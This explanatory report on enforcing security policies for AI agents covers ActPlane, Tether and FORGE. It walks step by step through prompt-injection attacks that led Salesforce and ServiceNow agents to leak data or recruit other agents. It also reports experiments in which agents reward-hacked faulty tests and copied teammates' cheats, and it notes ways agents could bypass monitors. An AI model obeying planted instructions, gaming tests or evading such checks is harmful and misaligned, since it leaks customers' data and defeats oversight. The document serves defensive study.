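Even a coding agent that enforces its list of permitted tools has trouble controlling shell commands. A check on tool calls examines a command's text before it runs, but the text may not reveal what the command will do. A project's ordinary build command might start one script that compiles the software and another that publishes it. A rule against publishing would miss this because the agent's request doesn't mention publishing. This can happen without an attack. Anthropic therefore recommends restricting network access when a company needs enforcement that doesn't depend on a command's wording.

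ActPlane checks effects in the kernel, the core of the operating system, through which programs open files, start other programs and connect to networks. The retailer could use a rule like this one to make an agent test the refund code before putting it into use:

```
source AGENT = exec "coding-agent"

rule test-refunds:
  block exec "deploy-refunds"
  if AGENT unless after exec "refund-tests" exits 0
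  since write "refunds/**"
  because "Test the refund code after your last edit."
```

The label `AGENT` spreads from the coding agent to every program it starts. If the agent edits the refund code and tries to deploy it before the tests have passed, ActPlane blocks the deployment and returns the reason. Once the tests pass (`exits 0`), the deployment can go ahead. If the agent edits the code again, it must rerun the tests. Instead of `block`, a rule can use `kill`, which ends the offending program, or `notify`, which sends advice and lets the action continue.

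ActPlane can also enforce a minimum set of rules. A central team loads these before the agent starts, and the agent can add rules for itself and its helpers but cannot weaken the central ones. This suits project files well, because the central team could forbid access to payment credentials everywhere and leave each project's agent to fill in the right test command. The agent's own rules are only an aid, since a compromised agent could write useless ones.

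ActPlane's second guarantee is that it checks every event that reaches its kernel hooks. It doesn't examine file contents, and a rule that names one program doesn't cover a different program with the same effect. About 45% of the rules in the study of project files were of a kind that ActPlane could enforce.

### How often ActPlane blocks the right thing

ActPlane's developers used a language model to translate 607 rules from real projects into ActPlane's language, for about three cents each. They tested 38 of the rules on 190 generated runs of a coding agent, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane got the agent to comply in 86 of those 114 runs, while pattern matching on tool calls did so in 38. ActPlane wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 acceptable runs (24%), and pattern matching with 28. The developers deliberately made the acceptable runs resemble violations, so ordinary work should produce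 fewer false blocks.

Translation errors caused most of the false blocks. A rule that is too broad blocks acceptable work, while one that is too narrow misses violations. After the translating model revised the rules behind the 28 failures once, the system handled 26 of those cases correctly. The retest used the same runs, so it probably overstates how well the revised rules would work on new ones.

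The agent complied far more often when ActPlane gave explanations. A version that gave only a generic denial detected nearly as many violations but got the agent to comply in 27 cases. It also interfered with only one acceptable run. This may be because many rules in the language only send advice, which has no effect if the agent never receives it.

*ActPlane* reports that, in a separate test on 361 workplace tasks, the system stopped 78 of the 106 tasks in which an unprotected agent had done something unsafe. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the unprotected agent had completed safely. Some of the unsafe tasks it missed involved harmful messages or file contents, which rules about system events can't detect.

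ActPlane's overhead was low. With 32 rules loaded, it added 1.9% to the time to replay an agent's work and 6.5% to the time to build the Linux kernel. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. No rule fired in these measurements, so they exclude the time an agent spends responding to a denial.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

ActPlane's test rule already depends on what the agent did before. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, take this further with a system that keeps a security label for every file and updates it as the agent works. Tether handles each shell command in four steps:

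1. It runs the command in a temporary layer over the file system, so that changes do not yet reach the real files. A proxy holds any network requests.
2. It records what the command asks the kernel to do and translates this into 11 types of action, such as reading, copying and uploading.
3. It checks the actions against the policy and the current labels. The proxy forwards a request only if the policy allows everything up to that point.
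4. If the whole command passes, Tether makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them.

In the example policy, confidentiality labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. Let *L*(*f*) be the label of file *f*, and let *T* be the label of the agent's own context, which starts as Public. Slightly simplified, the rules are:

- After the agent reads *f*, *T* becomes max(*T*, *L*(*f*)).
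- After it copies *f* over *g*, *L*(*g*) becomes *L*(*f*), or the label of *g*'s folder if that is higher.
- It may upload *f* to an outside site only if max(*T*, *L*(*f*)) is Public.

Suppose the retailer's customer list, `customers.csv`, is Sensitive and its other files are Public.

| Command | Change in labels | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` | None | Allow |
| Copy `customers.csv` over `report.txt` | `report.txt` becomes Sensitive | Allow |
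| Upload `report.txt` | None | Deny |
| Upload `status.txt` | None | Allow |

The first and third commands are identical, so a rule based on the command alone would have to treat them the same way. The last upload is allowed because copying a file does not put its contents into the agent's context. If the agent had displayed the customer list, *T* would have risen to Sensitive and the policy would have denied that upload too. Tether's labels travel with the data through any number of copies. Dogwood, the AWS language, logs past events instead, so its rules have to describe each chain of copies separately.

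### What Tether's proofs and tests cover

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean 4, software that can check mathematical proofs. They proved that if a policy must include a second policy, its own rules can't permit anything the second one denies. The retailer could therefore require one central policy in every project and let teams add their own rules. They also proved seven properties of their test policy, including that if the agent starts without data labeled Secret, none ever enters its context.

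The proofs begin after step 2, so they don't cover mistakes in translating kernel activity into actions. The team looked for these mistakes with generated test cases and with an agent that tried to defeat the system on ten tasks. The agent succeeded 40% of the time against an early version. The team then fixed the gaps it had exposed, and the agent never succeeded against the third version.

The main tests used recorded runs from two sets of system administration and software engineering tasks. The team compared Tether with Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature in which a second model reviews the agent's commands.

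| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Acceptable runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode with its default rules | 315 of 344 | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Tether's perfect score applies only to runs in which it could trace and interpret every action. In 28% of the runs in one set and 22% in the other, someone would have to judge what the content meant, such as whether new code in a permitted file was malicious, which no monitor of this type can do. Tether also cannot yet follow data through databases or background processes. It can block both entirely, but a developer working on the retailer's order database would have little use for an agent without database access.

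The false-block rate may also be lower than a company would see in practice. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too much, and they set each task's permitted files and network addresses from the task description. A company would have to prepare similar lists for its own projects, and developers often change their minds about a task halfway through.

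### The cost to developers

Because attacks are rare, even a false-block rate of 4.7% can mean that most blocked runs are acceptable. If the retailer's developers started 1,000 agent runs a day and one was an attack, Tether would block the attack and about 47 acceptable runs. The person reviewing these blocks might soon start approving everything.

The retailer would not consider all of those blocks mistakes. Of Tether's 74 false blocks, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task had not requested, and 7 involved undeclared outside sites. A company might want a person to review these. The other 17 came from commands that opened confidential files, such as a search of every folder on the machine. Tether cannot detect whether the agent used the contents of those files, so it treats them as used.

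Sistla and colleagues report that the tracing tool slowed their experiments and that faster ones exist, but they give no figure for the delay. ActPlane's delay would probably go unnoticed, because a single response from a model takes seconds. Waiting for a person is likely to take far longer, though Madatha has not measured how long Rel(AI)Build's compulsory reviews take. Another practical problem is that ActPlane and Tether both run on Linux, while Microsoft's search for agents began with Windows.

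These systems can expose an employee's activity as well as the agent's. Microsoft planned to let security teams investigate an agent's file access and network behaviour, and on a laptop the files may include private ones. Tether's proxy records the contents of web requests. It currently decrypts secure connections only for simulated services, but wider use would give the employer's software access to encrypted traffic. In an interactive session, Anthropic's Claude Code requires the developer's approval before console settings can make it log full exchanges with the model. It closes if the developer refuses, so somebody who needs it for work has little choice. A company could reduce the intrusion by monitoring only the programs that the agent starts, as ActPlane's rules can do.

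When guardrails often block legitimate work, developers push for exceptions. Tether's test policy has 24 rules and exempts temporary files, trusted programs and protected files that a task has to change. Sistla and colleagues point out that practical policies for SELinux, an older security system for Linux, took about five years to develop. If the retailer refuses every request for an exception, some developers may switch to an agent that its settings do not cover. The retailer should therefore repeat its search for unregistered agents after tightening the rules.

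An exception can have conditions. Tether's policy, for example, allows an agent to edit certain protected files only while its context contains nothing sensitive or untrusted. Under a similar rule, the retailer's developer could let an agent change the refund tool's configuration, but the permission would end as soon as the agent read a bug report from outside the company.

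## Agents that call other agents

A stranger's words can also reach an internal agent through another agent. For example, a customer might tell the retailer's refund assistant that a parcel never arrived. The assistant has no access to the courier's records, so it sends a request to the operations agent, which does. The operations agent is still internal, since only staff and the retailer's own systems use it. But the refund assistant is one of those systems, and its request may repeat whatever the customer typed. A customer can therefore try to influence the operations agent with one extra step, by going through the refund assistant.

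### ForcedLeak: from a public form to an internal agent

A web form can pass on a stranger's words in the same way. Salesforce sells software for keeping customer records, and Agentforce is its platform for agents that use them. Companies can also put Salesforce's Web-to-Lead form on their websites, which saves each visitor's details as a sales lead. In July 2025 the security company Noma reported a flaw, which it named ForcedLeak, that let an outsider use this form to get data out of Agentforce. The Hacker News (2025) describes the path in five steps:

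1. An attacker submits the form with instructions for an agent in the description field.
2. An employee asks Agentforce to process the lead, as part of ordinary work.
3. The agent follows both the employee's request and the attacker's instructions.
4. The agent retrieves sensitive information about leads from the company's records.
5. The agent sends this information, in the form of an image, to a web domain that the attacker controls.

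Salesforce limited where data could go to a list of permitted domains. But one domain had expired, and anybody could buy it for as little as five dollars. It was still on the list, so the check let the data through.

Salesforce took back the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to web addresses outside a list of trusted ones. According to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, these fixes were in place by 8 September, before the flaw became public on 25 September. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* show that in August the company also began requiring a person to confirm several standard actions, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. The advisories give prompt injection as the reason but don't mention ForcedLeak.

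A list of trusted web addresses blocks only one route for leaking data. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) describes how Capsule Security again used public forms to extract data from Agentforce, and from agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both vendors issued patches. In the Agentforce case, the agent sent the records by email, according to the news site Claw Times. Salesforce replied that it had fixed the specific scenario and that, by default, agents now need a person's confirmation before sending email. An employee who asked only for a summary of a lead has a fair chance of noticing a request to approve an email.

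### ServiceNow agents that recruit one another

ForcedLeak required only one agent. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found in 2025 that planted text could also make a fairly harmless agent recruit a more powerful one. Both agents were part of Now Assist, a product from ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to manage IT support tickets.

Now Assist agents can find and call each other even if no one has designed a workflow to connect them. They can do this only if the language model supports the feature, the agents belong to the same team, and each agent is "discoverable". The default settings meet all three conditions. ServiceNow automatically puts agents in the same team when a company deploys them to the same chat channel, so an administrator may connect two agents without realising it.

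Costello used two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One reads support tickets and categorises them, while the other can read, create and update records. Costello also created a user with few permissions, who could open tickets but couldn't read other people's. The attack then went as follows:

1. The low-privileged user opens a ticket that contains planted instructions.
2. An administrator asks the first agent to categorise the ticket.
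3. That agent cannot carry out the planted instructions alone, so the platform brings in the agent that manages records.
4. The second agent reads a confidential ticket and copies its contents into the attacker's own ticket.

The user could then read the confidential text. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email data outside the company. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout.

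ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation to make this clearer. Costello agreed in part, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, classifies the finding as risk research rather than an incident.

Costello recommends dividing agents into small teams and making powerful tools wait for a person's approval, since the attack works only if the tools run without supervision. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents, but both changes can be made using only ServiceNow's own settings. At the retailer, small teams would stop an agent that sorts complaints from calling one that pays refunds, but they would not help where the retailer wants two agents to work together, as with the lost parcel.

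### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy if someone tricks it into using its own authority on their behalf. The low-privileged ServiceNow user had no right to read the confidential ticket, but the agent did, and the user got the agent to read it. The author of a public form likewise has no access to a company's sales leads.

Ordinary access checks can miss this because they test the deputy's authority. When the record agent requested the confidential ticket, the system confirmed that an agent working for an administrator could read it, but did not check who had written the instructions.

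### Whose permissions should count?

A company has to decide which permissions apply when one agent calls another. One rule lets the called agent use its own permissions, while a stricter rule limits it to the permissions that every party in the chain shares.

In the retailer's case, let *C*, *A* and *O* be the sets of permissions of the customer, the refund assistant and the operations agent. If *E* is the set that applies when the operations agent does the work, the two rules are:

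- Own permissions: *E* = *O*
- Shared permissions: *E* = *C* ∩ *A* ∩ *O*

The symbol ∩ means "only what appears in all of these sets". In the table, order 1234 belongs to the customer in the chat and order 5678 belongs to someone else. The assistant serves every customer, so its account can access both orders. A customer has permission for a refund if they are entitled to ask for one.

| Permission | *C* | *A* | *O* | Own permissions | Shared permissions |
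|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read order 1234 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| Refund order 1234 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| Read order 5678 | No | Yes | Yes | Allow | Deny |
| Refund order 5678 | No | Yes | Yes | Allow | Deny |
| Read the courier's record for order 1234 | No | No | Yes | Allow | Deny |

If the operations agent uses its own permissions, a customer can read a stranger's order, 5678, by getting the assistant to forward a request about it. The shared rule prevents this only because it includes the customer's permissions. If it included only the two agents' permissions, *A* ∩ *O* would still contain both permissions for order 5678.

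The shared rule also blocks access to the courier's record, which was the reason for calling the operations agent. This is a general drawback, because adding a party to the chain can remove permissions but never add any. The assistant could still call another agent for its skill or to share the work, but not to gain access that the assistant or the customer lacks.

The retailer could solve this with a narrower permission that lets the customer, the assistant and the operations agent all get a yes-or-no answer to whether the parcel for order 1234 is lost. The shared set would then include that answer but not the rest of the courier's record. Someone would have to define such a permission for each kind of request that agents pass on, which takes work but also makes the retailer decide what customers can obtain.

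### When the attacker is not in the chain

Some products already limit an agent by its user's permissions. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Manage agents*, agents in one of its security products can use only the actions that are assigned to them and that the user's permissions allow. ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* says that agents run tools as the logged-in user, so that the log shows who was responsible.

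Neither version of the rule would have stopped Costello's attack. The chain consisted of an administrator and two agents, and the administrator was allowed to read the confidential ticket. The attacker had written text that one of the agents read, but had not called any agent. As Costello points out, the attacker's permissions had no effect.

The retailer could count authors as parties too. Let *S* be the permissions of whoever wrote the text the agent has read. The shared set then becomes *C* ∩ *A* ∩ *O* ∩ *S*. In Costello's test, this would have removed the confidential ticket from the set. But a stranger who fills in a public form has no permissions, so *S* and the shared set are both empty. The operations agent would lose every permission as soon as it opened a stranger's complaint and could no longer clear the week's tickets.

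A workable rule forbids only some actions after an agent has read outside text. It might let the agent categorise a complaint but not send a refund to a card mentioned in it. To apply such a rule, software needs a record of what influenced each action.

### How permitted steps add up to a breach

The same record is necessary when a policy concerns a whole chain. The retailer presumably has a policy that no customer may learn another customer's details. Agents that use their own permissions could break it in five permitted steps:

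1. A customer's message to the refund assistant includes a question about order 5678. Anyone may write to the assistant.
2. The assistant forwards the question. It may ask the operations agent about orders.
3. The operations agent reads order 5678. It may read every order.
4. The operations agent returns the delivery address to the assistant. Both belong to the retailer.
5. The assistant replies to the customer, which is its job.

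The policy forbids a connection between reading the order and sending the reply, which a check on either action alone can't detect. Cedar rules evaluate each call separately, so they could allow every step. Banning the operations agent from order 5678 would stop the leak, but the agent needs that order when the customer who owns it is missing a parcel.

Approvals can fail in a similar way. The retailer might have one agent propose refunds and another approve them. If both agents read the same ticket, an attacker's planted text reaches both, and the second agent's approval adds little protection.

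A chronological log isn't enough to find these connections. The operations agent might handle two cases at once, so that one customer's message appears in the log just before another customer's refund. A rule based on order alone would count the message as a cause of the refund, even if the agent had kept the cases separate. Separate logs for each agent would instead miss real connections whenever information passed from one agent to the other.

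### How FORGE follows information between agents

In *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) propose recording which events could have influenced which others. They first published the work in February and now call the system FORGE. It tracks messages, tool calls and tool results across several agents, whereas Tether, the system for coding agents in the previous section, keeps labels on files.

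FORGE stores these events in a graph, where each event has a link from every earlier event that went into it. A model's response gets a link from every message in the history that the model received, because nobody can tell which of them mattered. A tool's result gets a link from the call that requested it, and a message from one agent to another gets a link from the message that prompted it. FORGE follows the links backwards from a proposed action to find everything that may have influenced it.

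Administrators write the rules in a form of Datalog, a language in which a rule can refer to itself. The retailer's policy on customers' details could look like this:

```
OtherCustomer(e) :- ReadsOtherCustomer(e).
OtherCustomer(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), OtherCustomer(d).
Deny(a) :- SendsToCustomer(a), OtherCustomer(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first line puts a label on any event in which an agent reads the record of someone other than the customer in the chat. The second line passes the label on to every event that depends on a labelled one. The third line denies any message to the customer that has the label. Applied to the five steps above, the rules give these results:

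| Event | Depends on | Label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer's message | Nothing | No | None needed |
| 2. Assistant's request to the operations agent | 1 | No | Allow |
| 3. Operations agent reads order 5678 | 2 | Yes, from the first line | Allow |
| 4. Operations agent's answer | 2 and 3 | Yes, from the second line | Allow |
| 5. Assistant's reply to the customer | 1, 2 and 4 | Yes, from the second line | Deny |

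The rules don't name either agent, so they would still work if the information passed through five more agents. Before deciding, FORGE waits until the graph includes everything the action depends on. It also checks the identity of the user or agent. As in Cedar, a denial overrides a permission, and the agent receives an explanation.

The rules can also block harmless replies. Once the operations agent's answer is in the assistant's history, every later reply in that chat depends on it, so FORGE would block even an apology to the customer. To avoid this, the retailer would have to write a more precise rule, or the assistant would have to restart with a clean history.

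### What FORGE's tests found

In the simplest of Palumbo and colleagues' four main tests, an agent using GPT-4.1-mini summarised a document that contained planted instructions to email secret files to an outsider. With only a written instruction not to leak data, the agent sent the files in all five trials. With FORGE, no files got out in five trials under any of three sets of rules, and the agent still completed its legitimate task every time. The mean time rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds. Five trials of one attack on a small model are thin evidence of how often FORGE would succeed, but they show the mechanism working.

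The second test covered 164 airline and retail customer-service tasks, with three models and four attempts each. FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks, and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail tasks. But the share of airline tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed in all four attempts fell from 76% without FORGE to 68% with it. A policy can also be looser than it sounds. One airline rule requires the customer's confirmation before any booking or change, but accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation, so a "yes" to one booking could count for another.

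The third test centred on delegation, in a system where five specialised agents query a US database of drug labels. The rules allowed a query only if the right agent made it, the user had the right role, and a new approval had been given for that session. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, because it blocked 40 queries and the agents then obtained approval and tried again. The agents reached the correct answer in all 15 trials both with and without FORGE, but the mean time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds with it. At the retailer, requiring a new approval for each session would keep the operations agent from reusing a supervisor's approval of one refund in a later session.

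For the fourth test, the team used AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that arrive in the results of tool calls. They compared two sets of FORGE rules with a simpler filter, in which a model reads the user's request and picks the tools the agent may use. The strict rules block any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. The more flexible rules check whether the user asked for the action and where details such as the recipient came from. All four setups in the table also repeat the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

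| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, strict rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, flexible rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

Under the strict rules, an agent that reads outside text can then do little else, which is nearly the same problem as with the empty set of permissions. The flexible rules recover much of the lost work, but the tool filter stopped most attacks and let the agent finish more tasks. Going from 3.1% to 0.9% may be worth the unfinished work for an agent that pays out money, but probably not for one that only sorts tickets.

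Only the drug-label test involved several agents, and it included no attacks. The evidence that FORGE resists attacks comes from tests of single agents, so the expectation that it would stop an attack passing from agent to agent is based mainly on its design.

Palumbo and colleagues also demonstrate FORGE on four agents that serve one person, Alex. One agent handles private messages, and the others deal with Alex's manager, project team and an outside client. When the manager's agent asked about Alex's availability, the private agent's first answer mentioned medical appointments. FORGE blocked that answer, and the second gave only free and busy times. The rule that blocked it used a language model to judge answers, so a cleverly worded one could get through. A stricter rule, which no wording could get around, kept project data from the client until a vice-president had approved its release.

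The permitted connections in this demonstration also form a chain, in which the client's agent can question the project agent and the project agent can question Alex's private agent. A client's question could in principle reach the private agent in two steps, although the client's agent may not contact it directly.

### What FORGE has to assume

FORGE's guarantee depends on two assumptions about its instrumentation, the code that connects it to the agents. Every action that the policy covers must pass through FORGE before it takes effect, and FORGE must receive an accurate record of the events, links and identities. If both hold, an action that the rules deny cannot happen, but the rules themselves may still be wrong.

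To meet the first assumption, FORGE wraps the functions that several common agent frameworks use to run tools, and the methods that two Python libraries use to send web requests. An agent could still bypass FORGE, as it could bypass a gateway, by running a script that opens a network connection some other way.

Missing links are harder to notice than missing actions, because FORGE still makes a decision, but without some of the facts. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that links can be missing when one function starts several tasks at once and those tasks send messages that FORGE hasn't yet recorded. A similar gap could occur at the retailer if the refund assistant saved a customer's words in a ticket and the operations agent opened it the next day, because FORGE might have no link between the two events. The retailer could compensate by treating all ticket text as untrusted, whoever saved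 it.

Agents from different vendors would be another difficulty, because the retailer can add FORGE to its own code but probably can't add it to an agent that runs on Salesforce's or ServiceNow's servers. If such an agent forwarded a request, the graph would start where the request arrived and leave out the customer's message that led to it.

### Cheating that spreads through a group

FORGE can follow information only if a rule identifies it as a problem. Agents can also influence each other through ordinary shared work that no rule forbids them to read. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of influence, with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

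Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade any special treatment of the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An honest agent therefore failed the test or reported the task, while a cheating agent wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test expected. In most of the experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' work, where software had marked code as "accepted" if it passed the tests.

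Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases, while 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. When given that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions lacked the sentence.

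The record had a larger effect. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record still cheated. In another experiment, adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% cheated after three rounds. But in teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record labelled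 the earlier cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

Rules that check one call at a time may miss this because each agent used only permitted tools to read files, write code, run the tests and submit its work. A check on each submission can catch a cheat, as the AI reviewer did, but the rejected code stays where other agents can read it. A rule in FORGE could deny any submission that depends on a known cheat, but it would also block agents that had opened the same record and not cheated.

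Something similar could happen with the retailer's refunds, because the model supplies the reason for each one. If a shared history of closed cases showed that one agent had written `lost_parcel` for a damaged item and the gateway had paid the refund, other agents might do the same. Every call would pass the gateway's rule, so the retailer would be more likely to notice the false reasons by comparing the month's lost-parcel refunds with the courier's count of lost parcels.

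### What the experiments leave open about companies

The refund example is speculative, because all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a test that honest code could not pass. An agent with a normal way to finish its job has less reason to copy a cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't show how often a first cheat would arise in a company. The experiments also didn't compare public-facing agents with internal ones, or include customers or a gateway.

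The results also differed between models. Experiments 1 to 14 used a single OpenAI model. Other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, though the size of the effect varied. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models or tasks, since Vaid cites a study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

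Two less formal sources report different results. Import AI (2026) describes a run at Google DeepMind in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the grading software. Other agents learned of this cheat, which nobody had planted, through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34. By contrast, Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, put an approved cheat into a software project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the cheat, but none removed it.

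Vaid suggests labeling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. The retailer could use the courier's record as such a test, adding a refund to its agents' shared history only after the courier confirmed the loss. Deleting rejected cases from the history might also help, but Vaid did not test whether that stops cheating from spreading.
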